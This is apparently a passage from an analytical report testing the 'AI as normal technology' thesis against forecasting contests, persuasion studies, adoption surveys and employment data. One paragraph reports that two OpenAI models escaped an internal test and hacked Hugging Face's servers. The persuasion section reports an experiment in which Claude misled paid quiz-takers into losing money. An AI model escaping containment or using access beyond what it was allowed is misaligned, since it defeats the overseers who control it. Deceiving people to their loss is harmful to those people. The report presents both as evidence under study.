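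This claim can be tested, as the same author's cautionary example of chess shows. After the computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov argued for about two decades that a human and a computer playing together would beat the best computer alone. The author says this stopped being true around 2013, when the human no longer added anything. The same comparison could be made in medicine or law. If a doctor with an AI system does no better than the AI system alone, human abilities have not kept up in any sense that matters. The author also accepts that Narayanan and Kapoor made testable predictions about forecasting and persuasion elsewhere in their essay, so the charge of being true by definition doesn't apply to all of it.

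The other side of the dilemma is about the word "normal". A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is AI as Normal Technology a misnomer*, responds to an interview in which Narayanan seemed to say that AI systems could make most or all of a chief executive's big decisions. The post's author worried about misreading him, but thinks that if the view allows AI to develop gradually, over a few decades, into something that can replace people in much of what they do, "normal" is "just the wrong word for this".

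Ethan Zuckerman had raised a related worry in Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025), which argues that AI is far more unknowable than technologies like electricity. Narayanan and Kapoor agree that AI's effects are unpredictable, but they don't see this as abnormal because they say the same was true of cars and social media. They also write that *AI as Technology* would ideally have been a better title, and that they added "normal" to signal that they oppose treating AI as an exception.

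The word "normal" therefore covers a great deal. Thompson credits Narayanan and Kapoor with pointing out that it is normal for a new technology to create bubbles and powerful monopolies. In the joint statement, they accept that AI could automate most cognitive tasks in the long run. If a technology can do all this and still be normal, neither the size of its effects nor their unpredictability could make it abnormal. The remaining tests are how fast the change happens and whether people stay in control, and Narayanan and Kapoor disagree most clearly with the forecasters on these two points.

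The blogger theahura (2026), in *AI is not a normal technology*, thinks the debate is really about AI's abilities. Whether any jobs will be left for people depends, almost by definition, on whether AI can do everything they can do, only better. The argument assumes that AI will end up doing any job it does better than a person. New kinds of work won't help, because AI will take those too. On this view, news about AI's abilities is the most important evidence there is, and Narayanan and Kapoor are wrong to dismiss it.

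But even if theahura is right about where AI is heading, "end up" could mean in 3 years or in 60. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI does not take over a job as soon as it can do the work better, because laws, habits and the rest of the workplace slow the change.

### What the thesis rules out

The causal claim does rule out some outcomes. If obstacles outside AI systems limit their effects, AI can't transform the economy while those obstacles remain. A leap in AI's abilities, followed within two or three years by a large change in employment or productivity across most industries, would be very hard to reconcile with the thesis.

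The view also implies that AI cannot learn certain kinds of work entirely in the laboratory. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, Cotra and Narayanan extend the point about self-driving cars to tasks such as booking travel, and add that people may not want to be test subjects while developers fix a system's faults. If a company released an AI system that did such work reliably from its first day, without a long period of trial and error in the real world, Narayanan would be wrong about this limit.

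News about AI's abilities is sometimes relevant, though. The original essay predicts that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, and a breakthrough could refute that directly. Narayanan and Kapoor's views on safety also rely on defenders being able to keep up with attackers, rather than on slow adoption. In their May 2026 reply to Thompson, they acknowledge that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for organizations to adopt anything. A sudden, large improvement in AI's ability to break into computers would therefore matter immediately for their safety argument.

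Helen Toner (2026), a former OpenAI board member, recounts that in July 2026 two OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and hacked into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Kate Klonick (2026), a legal scholar, thinks the real lesson is about how hype leads regulators to the wrong solutions, not about AI going rogue. Either way, the break-in is awkward for the guide's claim that risks come from deployment and not from development, since one of the models was unreleased and OpenAI was only testing them. A defender could reply that giving a model access to tools and a network is already a kind of deployment. That may be a sensible definition, but a defender who stretched it far enough could attribute any harm an AI system causes to deployment, and then no incident could count against the claim.

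The claim about speed has a similar weakness, because a long causal chain can still be fast. Kokotajlo told Narayanan that the obstacles to using AI are "extremely important", but he thinks superintelligent AI would get through them in about a year instead of about twenty. He based this on how fast the United States turned car factories into aircraft factories during the Second World War. He also estimated that SpaceX makes progress about five times as fast as Boeing. If superintelligent AI beat the best human organizations by a similar margin, it could transform the economy in perhaps a third or a fifth of the time the wartime conversion took.

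Narayanan answered that speeding up one step of a process leaves the other steps as slow as before. The internet lets people look up a fact in seconds instead of going to the library, but it did not make knowledge work ten times as productive, because looking things up was only one part of the work. Kokotajlo thinks people, or AI systems, can often find a way around such bottlenecks.

Both accept that there are obstacles between a new ability and its effects, but they disagree about whether these take one year or twenty to overcome. Without a stated length of time, the claim that AI's effects come at the end of a long chain is close to the truism that Casper describes.

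The April 2025 essay did give a timescale, "decades", and the thesis depends on it. The forecasters reject that timescale, so the thesis is not a truism. The timescale also fits the word "normal", because earlier general-purpose technologies took decades to spread. The thesis could still be wrong if AI spreads through the economy much faster than those technologies did.

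## Have its predictions about AI's abilities held up?

Narayanan and Kapoor accept that AI can far surpass people at chess, but they expect this in few important tasks outside games. They argue that in many real-world tasks, chance limits how well anyone can do, and skilled people are already close to that limit. They call the error that remains at the limit "irreducible". On this basis, the April 2025 essay predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, particularly if those people work in teams and have simple automated tools. It also predicts that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own self-interest.

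A strong enough result could refute either prediction at any time, but because neither has a deadline, no result could conclusively confirm either one.

### What would count as failure

The forecasting prediction would be wrong only if AI beat human forecasters by more than luck could explain, and by enough to matter to someone who relies on forecasts. The essay gives no figure for that margin, so "meaningfully" is the vaguest word in the prediction.

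"Trained" is easier to define. In the 1980s the psychologist Philip Tetlock began collecting predictions from experts on politics and economics, and found that they did barely better than chance. He later identified a small group of people who were good at forecasting and called them superforecasters (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). They are the obvious people to compare with AI.

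The "simple automated tools" surely include spreadsheets and software that combines a team's forecasts into one, but not a modern AI forecaster. This exclusion matters because a team that could consult the AI could match it by copying its answers. The AI could then win only if people made its forecasts worse by changing them.

The persuasion prediction is about getting people to act against their own interest, so a change of opinion would not refute it. Voting for a different candidate is an action, but it isn't obviously against the voter's interest. A clear case would be giving up money for nothing worth having. To refute the prediction, AI would have to get people to do such things substantially more often than salespeople and others who persuade for a living.

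### AI against superforecasters

The Forecasting Research Institute, whose president is Tetlock, runs ForecastBench, a continuing test. All its questions are about the future, so AI systems can't have memorized the answers. Half concern data series such as share prices, and half come from forecasting websites and prediction markets, where people bet on events.

In October 2025 the superforecasters were well ahead of the best AI model, with a Brier score of 0.081 against 0.101 (lower is better), according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* It projected that AI would catch up in late 2026. The institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that by July 2026 several AI systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The top system came from the company Cassi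 AI. If it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance alone would produce a gap at least as large as the observed one about 41% of the time.

In the autumn, Harford reported that superforecasters scored 68.9, the best specialized AI scored 68.8, and ordinary people averaged 62.8. On this scale, 100 is perfect and always answering 50% gives a score of 50. Even the best forecasters are far from perfect, since someone could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that happened and a 31.1% chance to everything that didn't.

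The prediction allows for equality, and the institute considers its results more consistent with equality than with an AI lead. But the results are a poor test of what Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' services, objects in *Not So Fast* that the human forecasts all date from July 2024. The superforecasters also worked largely alone, and Good Judgment cites randomized trials in which teams beat individuals. Some of the questions have nothing to do with geopolitics, such as whether Messi would outscore Ronaldo at the World Cup. Good Judgment has a commercial interest in the matter, but Narayanan and Kapoor did specify teams and geopolitical events.

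Another problem is that forecasters can see a market's price before they answer a question taken from that market. The price is itself a forecast, made by everyone who has bet. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, calculated that someone who copied the price would score about 70.9 on these questions. Superforecasters scored 75.6 and Cassi's system 76.6. Of 527 entries, 442 did significantly worse than the price, and none demonstrably beat it once Dominus allowed for the number of entries tested. The institute's basic models scored 51.5 without the price, hardly better than always answering 50%, and 68.1 with it. The leading systems have search tools that those models lack, so they may depend less on the price.

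### Live tournaments

Metaculus, the forecasting website, runs tournaments in which people and AI systems (bots) answer the same questions over the same period. It combines the forecasts of ten professional forecasters (Pros) into a team forecast, usually by taking the median. It does the same for the ten best bots, which it picks by their results on other questions. The bots can't see the Pros' forecasts. The table uses figures from *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026). A negative score means the Pros were more accurate.

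| Season | Bot team's score against the Pros | Clear winner |
|---|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | −11.3 | Pros |
| October–December 2024 | −8.9 | None |
| January–March 2025 | −17.7 | Pros |
| April–June 2025 | −20.03 | Pros |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | None |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | None |

The bots fell further behind in the first half of 2025 and had almost caught up by spring 2026. That spring the Pros did better on 64% of the 99 shared questions, but Metaculus explains that many of the bots' wins were by larger margins. Nine of the ten Pros individually beat every bot, but by summer only four did.

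These tournaments are fairer than ForecastBench because they use current human forecasts rather than ones from 2024. They still don't quite match the prediction, because the questions ranged from Tesla's deliveries to public health and the human team was a statistical average rather than a group of people debating one another.

Live results also deserve more weight than tests on past events. In November 2025, *AIA Forecaster* (2025) described an AI system whose results on ForecastBench were already statistically indistinguishable from those of superforecasters. The system had answered questions about past events, so its web searches could have turned up the answers. Its developers estimated that 1.65% of search results had this problem. Metaculus judged in *AI forecasting in 2026*, published in May, that no claim so far that AI had matched superforecasters had been tested rigorously enough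 to rule out such leaks or luck.

The essay used elections as its example. Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) compared the company's superforecasters with a prediction market on 16 US races the day before the vote. The superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.086 and the market had 0.101 (lower is better), assuming the Democrat won a race in Alaska that was still too close to call. The superforecasters would also be ahead if the Democrat lost. The market's forecast therefore still had some room for improvement, and the obvious next step is to include the best bots in the same comparison.

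### Better or just faster?

AI outperforms people at forecasting by some measures. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, tried a commercial AI forecaster for *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a July 2026 post on his blog, Astral Codex Ten. In five minutes and for $8, it estimated a 7% chance that colds would become half as common by 2040. A human superforecaster estimated 5 to 10%. Hiring a team of superforecasters can take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

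Alexander also met a founder who said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months. The AI can bet on hundreds of questions a week, which people don't have time to do, so such a profit doesn't necessarily mean it forecasts better than the best people.

In their September 2025 guide, Narayanan and Kapoor explain that forecasting is unlike chess, where heavy computation gives AI a decisive advantage in speed. They think well-trained teams with simple tools can "squeeze (almost) all the juice there is to squeeze" from the available information. The forecaster Robert de Neufville used to doubt that language models were suited to forecasting, but he is now less sure that human judgment is so important. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he argues that people often use judgment because a full analysis would take too long. AI can do that analysis. For one question,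 a bot read election results in Amharic from the Ethiopian election board's files. De Neufville works with the company that made the bot, but his argument is good, and it gives a reason to expect that AI's speed will eventually make its forecasts more accurate.

AI has so far only drawn level with human forecasters, so the forecasting prediction still holds, but by a much smaller margin than when Narayanan and Kapoor made it. Parity in 2026 does little to decide between the two camps, since both would expect AI to get that far. Later results will distinguish between them. Alexander makes the same point on Astral Codex Ten and thinks the answer should be decisive by about mid-2028. The small change between spring and summer 2026 might be the start of a plateau, but it could easily be due to chance.

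### Persuasion

There is less evidence about the persuasion prediction, because most research on AI persuasion measures opinions rather than actions. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) had nearly 77,000 people talk with 19 language models about more than 700 political issues. The models changed people's stated views, and the methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. But people can agree more strongly with a policy without acting against their own interests, so even a very large effect would not contradict the prediction.

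An experiment with money at stake came closer. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid people for correct answers in an online quiz. A persuader, either a person or a version of Anthropic's Claude, chatted with them and argued for a right or a wrong answer. The human persuaders earned a bonus for succeeding, but Claude was more persuasive, including when it argued for wrong answers, and the people it misled earned less.

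The misled quiz-takers acted against their own interest by choosing answers that lost them money, but they thought those answers were right, just as most fraud victims think they are making a sensible investment. If the prediction covers this kind of deception, and there seems to be no good reason to exclude it, the quiz is evidence against it. But the sums were small, and the human persuaders were motivated amateurs. A professional might have done as well as Claude or better.

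Narayanan and Kapoor observe in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that AI had not manipulated elections in the way many people predicted. That is evidence of how people have used AI and how voters responded, but weak evidence of how persuasive AI could be. They also mention "AI psychosis", in which a chatbot's flattery feeds someone's delusions. Such cases suggest that AI can lead some people to harm themselves without anyone intending it, but they include no human persuader to compare it with.

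These experiments don't test whether AI can outdo trained persuaders at persuading people to accept a serious loss. Researchers can't reasonably try to make people give up their savings, so a good test may not come for a long time.

### Did the clarification move the target?

In the AI Futures Project's rebuttal, Alexander objected that there is no reason to put the limit of possible skill at the human level. The best forecasters of 1980 were pundits, but superforecasters, and then teams of superforecasters, have since overtaken them. He conceded that forecasting was a well-chosen example and might not leave much room for improvement.

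Narayanan and Kapoor answered in the guide that they had never meant that human performance was fixed. Irreducible error depends on the data available, so better polls make better forecasts possible. Training can also improve human forecasters, and some of that training may come from research done with AI. Progress in AI can therefore improve "both sides of the human-AI comparison".

Much of this was already in the essay, which had a section arguing that biology does not fix human ability, and its original prediction was about people with tools. The timing also suggests that the proponents weren't moving the target. They published the clarification in September 2025, when they had little reason to weaken the prediction, because a few months earlier the Pros had beaten the bots by 20 points, the Pros' largest win in the series.

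A movable limit does not by itself protect the prediction from being proved wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor predicted how AI would compare with people, and the limit is only their explanation for it. If AI clearly beat trained teams using simple tools, the prediction would be wrong wherever the limit turned out to be.

The guide attributes human intelligence to the mastery of "our tools including AI", which suggests that the human forecasters could use an AI forecaster themselves. As de Neufville notes, top forecasters already use AI for research. If people could use the same AI they were being compared with, the prediction would be much harder to disprove, because people who added nothing to the AI's forecasts could still tie with it. The guide does repeat the condition that the tools be relatively simple, so Narayanan and Kapoor haven't abandoned the original prediction, but they have made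 it easier for someone to abandon it later without noticing.

People's forecasts have also been far from the limit on at least one subject, AI's own progress. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, writes that the best forecasters have underestimated it every year. In the summer of 2026 they gave AI a 5% chance of solving one of mathematics' Millennium Prize problems that year, which it then did. A forecaster could learn to correct for an error that keeps going in the same direction, so the error isn't irreducible. But AI forecasters made the same mistake, so this doesn't show that they outperform anyone.

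### A question with a date

The forecasting prediction would be much easier to judge in a form like this:

> In a contest ending on 31 December 2028, will an AI system beat a team of trained human forecasters by at least 0.015 in average Brier score on at least 400 yes-or-no questions about elections, wars, treaties and other geopolitical events?

The team would have at least ten superforecasters or Metaculus Pros, who could discuss the questions and update their forecasts as often as the AI system did. They could use spreadsheets, software that combines forecasts, and search engines without AI answers, but no language models. An independent organization would write the questions, leave out any already traded on a prediction market, and keep each side's forecasts hidden from the other. It would also choose the AI system beforehand, because the best of several hundred entries may just have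 been lucky.

The answer is yes if the AI system's lead is at least 0.015 and the 95% confidence interval for that lead excludes zero, which would mean the prediction had failed. If the contest is held and either condition is not met, the answer is no, which would mean only that the prediction had not failed by 2029. If nobody holds the contest, the question is void.

The threshold is a judgment based on superforecasters' recent lead over AI. In early 2026 they led the best AI models by 0.017, which the Forecasting Research Institute's *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* equated with about a year of AI progress. If that was a meaningful lead for people, a similar lead would be meaningful for AI. The number of questions matters because the 99 questions in Metaculus's spring tournament left a margin of error of about 3.6 points, nearly three times the gap between the teams.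 Four times as many questions would roughly halve that margin. The date gives AI time to pull ahead if it is going to. The median superforecaster expected AI to beat the ForecastBench benchmark by 2028, according to a survey discussed in Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

Narayanan and Kapoor might prefer a different threshold, and they could now state it and how likely they think a yes is. The organizers could also add a second human team that was allowed to use any AI. If the AI system beat only the team without AI, the April 2025 prediction would have failed, but people with AI would still be keeping up. If it beat both teams, giving people AI would not have been enough for them to keep up.

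## Have its predictions about adoption and work held up?

The normal-technology thesis is mainly about what happens after invention, so Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about adoption and work test it more directly than those about forecasting and persuasion. The table grades four of the adoption and work predictions by how easily an outside observer could tell if they failed.

| Prediction | Testability | When it could first fail |
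|---|---|---|
| AI's transformative effects will take decades | Fair: the timescale is rough, and "transformative" has no threshold | From about 2028, if the forecasters are right |
| AI will spread slowly in high-consequence tasks | Poor, until someone lists the tasks | Now |
| 2027 will look much like 2025 | Good | During 2027 |
| People will outperform the best AI at many jobs for at least 50 years | Fair: it can fail early, but nobody can confirm it before 2075 | When strong AGI arrives |

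The prediction about 2027 is the easiest to check, but it hardly helps distinguish the two camps' views, since Kokotajlo also expected 2027 to look ordinary. In their joint Asterisk statement, both camps expected that even early 2029 would probably look basically like late 2025, with people still employed to do most things.

The estimate of "decades" is based on the history of earlier technologies. Narayanan and Kapoor cite the economic historian Paul David, who found that the productivity gains from electricity took nearly 40 years to appear after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station. A similar delay after ChatGPT's release in November 2022 would last until about 2062. Even if "decades" means only two, a transformation before the early 2040s would be earlier than the thesis predicts.

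The 50-year prediction is about whether people or AI do a job better, so employment figures can't settle it. A person might keep a job that AI does better because the law requires a human or customers prefer one. Testing the prediction would require comparing people with AI directly, job by job. Strong AGI would refute it almost by definition. In November 2025, the forecasters' median dates for strong AGI were 2030 for Kokotajlo, 2033 for Larsen and 2035 for Lifland.

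### Users or hours?

The two camps can look at the same survey and disagree about whether AI is spreading fast. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI. Narayanan and Kapoor pointed out in their Knight First Amendment Institute essay that most of these adults used it rarely, so they used it in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults after three years, but that comparison doesn't account for hours of use or the higher price of a computer. Narayanan and Kapoor thought that generative AI might have spread much more slowly than the PC by some measures.

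Bick, Blandin and Deming, the economists who ran the survey, concluded that generative AI had spread as fast as the PC at work, and faster than either the PC or the internet overall. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* also found that people were adopting AI faster than most technologies in history, citing ChatGPT's growth to 100 million users within two months as one example.

Narayanan and Kapoor reply in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that ChatGPT's users in its first two months were curious early adopters, and that it apparently had only about 200 million users a year later. Two months is also too short for people to change how they work. They do accept that AI's spread feels dramatically faster. In the 1990s people got used to the internet gradually as computers became cheaper, but now a new AI feature reaches everyone at once, and everyone has to decide whether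 to use it. They think this has probably made AI spread only slightly faster.

Their figure of under 1% of ChatGPT users for "thinking" models is now out of date, since it describes the period before GPT-5.

The AI Futures Project thinks hours of use are the wrong measure, since Amazon has changed retail even though the average person spends only a few minutes a week on it. The project argues that professionals have taken up AI without waiting for their institutions, citing surveys in which 76% of doctors used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, the share of legal professionals using AI rose from 19% to 79% in one year, and 62% of programmers used AI for coding. A hospital that wanted a sepsis predictor had to hold meetings, pay millions of dollars and train its staff, whereas a doctor can just open a chatbot. The project concludes that Narayanan and Kapoor were looking at the most cautious adopters,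 when the most aggressive ones will set the pace of adoption.

Narayanan and Kapoor cited a very different figure for doctors. In an American Medical Association survey, about 12% said in 2024 that they asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before. "Clinical decisions" covers much more than second opinions, so both figures could be right, but each side cited the one that supported its view.

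Aggressive adopters set the pace only when other people can't hold them back. An AI company that uses its own models to do research doesn't need anyone else to change, but a law firm that drafts its filings ten times faster still has to wait for the court. The forecasters' argument is therefore strongest for AI research and weakest for the regulated industries that Narayanan and Kapoor write about most.

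### Adoption in 2026

By May 2026, 62% of American adults used generative AI and 45% of workers used it for their jobs, according to Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (2026). In the same survey, the share of work hours in which people used AI rose from 4.1% in late 2024 to 6.3% in the second quarter of 2026, according to the FRED Blog's *Does generative AI save time at work?*

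Comparing 6.3% with the essay's 0.5% to 3.5% would exaggerate the growth. Bick, Blandin and Deming's *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Work Hours Assisted* gives the newer figures as midpoints between a low and a high estimate. The survey's current figure for adults using AI in August 2024 is also higher, at 45% rather than the 40% the essay quoted. Within the newer series, hours grew by about 50% in 18 months, which is fast growth from a low level.

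Both camps predicted in a joint statement that AI would spread fairly gradually until strong AGI arrived, so gradual adoption is consistent with both views. The details slightly favor Narayanan and Kapoor. Equitable Growth describes adoption as widespread but shallow. In more than 80% of occupations, at least a fifth of workers use AI, but the share of tasks for which most workers use it is below 3%. Workers who have used AI for at least six months use it for more of their tasks, which suggests that learning to use it takes time and effort. The normal-technology thesis treats such learning as a limit on adoption, whereas the AI Futures Project had called AI "near-trivial to integrate into various workflows".

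Use can also rise quickly within one profession. Scientists used AI in 3.9% of their work hours in the second quarter of 2025 and 10.1% a year later, according to Bick and colleagues. The figure was higher in the first quarter of 2026, at 12.7%, so some of the change is probably noise from a small sample.

Surveys of companies are harder to interpret. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that 18% of US firms used AI between November 2025 and January 2026, usually in three or fewer parts of the business. Large firms were more likely to use it, so the firms using AI employed 32% of workers. In France, Genre and Parpais (2026) found that 67% of firms with at least 20 employees used generative AI early in 2026. The French survey left out the smallest firms, so the gap doesn't show that France is ahead. US estimates also depend on whether firms or individuals are surveyed. Allen (2026),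 in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy*, compared the 18% figure for firms with a survey of individuals, about 41% of whom used generative AI for work.

Part of that difference supports the forecasters. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* found that workers sometimes use AI at firms that have not adopted it, as the AI Futures Project described. OpenAI's *From assistance to execution* (2026) reported that the top 10% of its business customers generated 8.3 times as much AI output per user as typical firms, and that the gap was widening.

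But a gap between leaders and laggards is common with new technologies. The technology scholar Vinsel (2026) argues in *GenAI as Normal Technology Adoption* that AI's spread so far has been "totally normal, and boring even". In his account, a few early adopters show what a tool can do, and most people wait until its usefulness is obvious. The leaders' heavy use would favor the forecasters only if it let those leaders transform their industries without waiting for the laggards.

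### Tasks where mistakes are costly

Narayanan and Kapoor based their prediction about high-consequence tasks on roughly 50 uses of software to make decisions about individuals, such as who is likely to commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most used simple, decades-old statistical methods. The AI Futures Project replied that this was a relic of the 2010s, before language models.

The 2026 data cover language models, and they partly support the prediction. Researchers rate occupations by their "exposure" to AI, meaning how much of the work AI could in principle do. The exposure ratings predict that 61% of medical secretaries use AI, but Equitable Growth found that only 16.8% do. Use is also lower than expected for prescribing treatments and checking documents for compliance with rules. Equitable Growth attributes this to privacy rules and the consequences of errors, the obstacles Narayanan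 and Kapoor described.

Workers use AI for legal research, by contrast, more than the task's exposure would suggest. Computer programmers are at or near 80%. None of this shows that AI has become the norm in high-consequence work, but legal research is not trivial, because a lawyer who relies on an invented precedent can seriously harm a client.

Narayanan and Kapoor point out that most tasks are mundane even in high-risk jobs. They also think a doctor who asks a chatbot for a second opinion is using it sensibly, because even unreliable AI can catch errors. Both points are reasonable, but the prediction would become a moving target, and could never fail, if a defender decided that a task was mundane only after AI had spread to it.

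One solution is to count only cases in which AI's decision takes effect without a qualified person's approval. This would include a prescription that AI issued by itself and exclude second opinions and draft contracts. The rule also fits the thesis, which is about whether people stay in control.

### Productivity

The essay estimated that workers used AI for 0.5% to 3.5% of their work hours, and converted this into a labor productivity gain of 0.125 to 0.875 percentage points. That implies an hour with AI is about 25% more productive than one without it. The same calculation gives a gain of about 1.6% for mid-2026. The FRED Blog reports a slightly higher figure from workers themselves, who estimated that AI saved them 2.2% of their work hours, up from an earlier estimate of 1.6%.

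These figures are for the total gain so far, which has been growing by roughly half a percentage point a year. They may be too high, because people are not very good at estimating how much time a tool saves them, and someone who finishes early doesn't necessarily do more work.

Companies report mixed results. Genre and Parpais found that 31% of the French firms using generative AI had already seen productivity gains. Yet 38% named a lack of uses as the main obstacle to using it more. Firms expected larger gains over the next three years, along with a moderate loss of jobs. For economies as a whole, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) calls the evidence early and mixed, though gains in narrow tasks are measurable.

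Thompson noted in May 2026 that US economic growth was average three and a half years after ChatGPT's release, and counted this in favor of the normal-technology thesis. Average growth is weak evidence against the forecasters, because in *AI 2027* the economy doesn't change much until 2028. The rising time savings are evidence against the view that AI is a passing fad, but neither camp holds that view.

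### Jobs

The best employment data come from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used ADP's records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million US workers a month at the same group of firms. Total employment there rose by about 6% between November 2022 and June 2026. It rose by about 4% even in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, so there is no sign of widespread job losses.

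Young people have done much worse. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment fell by about 11% in the 40% of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the rest. Their employment in the exposed occupations was therefore about 19% lower than if it had grown as it did in the others (0.89 ÷ 1.10 ≈ 0.81). This gap was 15% in July 2025. It exists mainly because firms are hiring fewer young people, and it is concentrated in occupations where people use AI to automate tasks. Experienced workers have no comparable gap.

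Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not claim that AI caused all of this, or even most of it. The gap shrinks when they account for education, and some differences between the two groups of occupations began before ChatGPT. The gap is also larger in ADP's data than in national surveys. But it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they leave out technology firms.

Banque de France's *Generative AI*, published in October 2026, found a similar pattern in France, according to figures reported in Le Monde Informatique's *IA générative*. By March 2026, hiring on permanent contracts had fallen by 28% since November 2022 in the most exposed occupations, which include translators and journalists, and by 7.5% in the least exposed. This amounts to about 75,000 fewer permanent hires a year among people aged 21 to 29. But departures among young people already in exposed occupations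 also fell by 23%. Total employment did not differ significantly between firms that used AI intensively and other firms.

Both camps expected people to remain employed at this stage. In a joint statement, they predicted that, before strong AGI, people whose tasks AI took over would probably be able to switch to other tasks. That seems true of experienced workers so far. The prediction, which didn't distinguish by age, fits young people less well, because they can't switch tasks within a job if they haven't been hired.

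The youth gap does not clearly favor either view. A defender of the normal-technology thesis can say that new technologies have always destroyed some jobs, and the April 2025 essay acknowledged large losses among copywriters and translators. A forecaster can say that AI is replacing the least experienced workers first and will replace the others later. Employment among experienced workers would help distinguish the two explanations, because only the second implies that job losses will spread to them.

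### Measures that could separate the views before 2030

The share of work hours in which people use AI gets a lot of attention, but it is a poor test of the thesis. It will reach about 11% by the end of 2029 if it keeps growing by the same amount each year, or about 17% if it keeps growing by the same percentage, and neither result would surprise either camp. The measure would also miss the complete replacement of workers, which is the outcome the forecasters care about most, because a replaced worker's hours would disappear from the survey instead of counting as hours with AI.

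At its recent pace, the youth gap would reach about a third by the end of 2029. Both camps could still explain a gap that size as they do now, so it isn't a much better test.

Better measures would track whether AI is changing many industries at once or making serious decisions without people. The thresholds in the next table are this report's own, and neither camp has endorsed them. Meeting any one of them by the end of 2029 would count strongly against the normal-technology thesis.

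| Measure | Threshold | Reason for the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations | At least 15% lower than if it had kept pace with less exposed occupations, in both payroll and government data | The youth gap was this large in July 2025, and experienced workers had no comparable gap in 2026 |
| Growth in US output per hour | At least 4.5% a year on average over 2028 and 2029 | This is about twice the average since the Second World War |
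| New US prescriptions that AI issues without a clinician approving each one | At least 10% | Prescribing is clearly a high-consequence task, and pharmacies record who prescribed each drug |

The employment measure needs both kinds of data because the youth gap is larger in ADP's records than elsewhere. Productivity growth should be averaged over two years because a recession can briefly raise output per hour when the least productive workers lose their jobs first. Fast productivity growth could also have causes other than AI, so it would be much stronger evidence if it were highest in the industries that used AI most.

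Defenders of the thesis could explain away a single crossed threshold. If AI wrote 10% of prescriptions but little else changed, Narayanan and Kapoor would be wrong about one important task but could still be right about the economy. If the productivity and employment thresholds were both crossed, it would be very hard to maintain that AI's transformative effects take decades.

If none of them is crossed, the forecasters' case will be weakened much less, because two of their three median dates for strong AGI fall after 2030 and Kokotajlo expects the economy to need about another year to change once superintelligence exists. Economic data from before 2030 could therefore weaken the normal-technology thesis far more than its rival.

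## What have the proponents said would change their minds?

Narayanan and Kapoor made their clearest concession in November 2025, in a joint statement in Asterisk with Nicholas Carlini and three of the people who wrote *AI 2027*. They wrote that if strong AGI arrives and people deploy it within the next decade, "the normal technology view has failed and/or is no longer useful".

This condition has a deadline of November 2035, and the statement defines strong AGI. The two camps disagree about whether the condition will be met, since the forecasters think strong AGI will more likely than not arrive by then. The proponents therefore accept that at least one possible event would count against their thesis.

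But the condition would give almost no warning. Strong AGI has to do virtually everything people do, faster and more cheaply, so once it was in use, people would notice without a test. The forecasters add in a footnote that AI might stop being normal somewhat earlier, especially if it takes a long time to go from doing most jobs to doing nearly all of them. If they are right, a government that waited for strong AGI before changing course would act too late.

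### Ways around the concession

Narayanan and Kapoor regard AGI as a joint property of a system and its environment, which could make the condition harder to meet. On this view, a system might match the best lawyers only in countries whose courts accept its filings. Obstacles to using AI then become part of the definition of AGI, so slow adoption could keep a system from counting as strong AGI, however capable it was.

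The idea behind this is sensible, because strong AGI has to adapt and work with others as well as top humans do, and a company can't establish that with laboratory tests alone. But a fair trial wouldn't require adoption across the whole economy. If employers in a few dozen varied occupations tried the system and it did better than their best workers, it would be unreasonable to deny that it was strong AGI because other employers hadn't tried it yet.

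The statement also mentions "a more gradual route" to strong AGI, on which the framework might remain helpful. "Gradual" most naturally means longer than a decade, since the statement contrasts this route with arrival within that time. A defender who called an arrival in 2034 gradual would be changing the condition. It is much less clear what Narayanan and Kapoor would concede if strong AGI arrived in 2037.

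Another difficulty is recognizing AGI. Two months before the joint statement, Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that people won't necessarily know whether someone has built AGI, even afterwards, partly because measurement is poor and partly because the concept is vague. This applies less to the joint statement, whose definition is more precise than most.

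The looser term "AGI" still causes confusion. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), a July keynote at a machine learning conference, Narayanan agreed that AGI is already here in the sense that today's AI has the potential to transform the economy over a couple of decades, as people deal with the obstacles to using it. He listed unreliability among those obstacles, so he wasn't saying that strong AGI had arrived, and the remark does not trigger the concession.

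Finally, saying that the framework is "no longer useful" is different from saying that it "failed". If strong AGI arrived in 2030, a defender could say that AI had been a normal technology until then and that the framework had only now stopped applying. The forecasters would agree that AI had been normal until then, because both camps accept in the joint statement that AI will be normal before strong AGI. But the April 2025 essay predicted that transformative effects would take decades, and that prediction would be wrong if the framework stopped applying after five years.

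### Why the two camps could not find an earlier test

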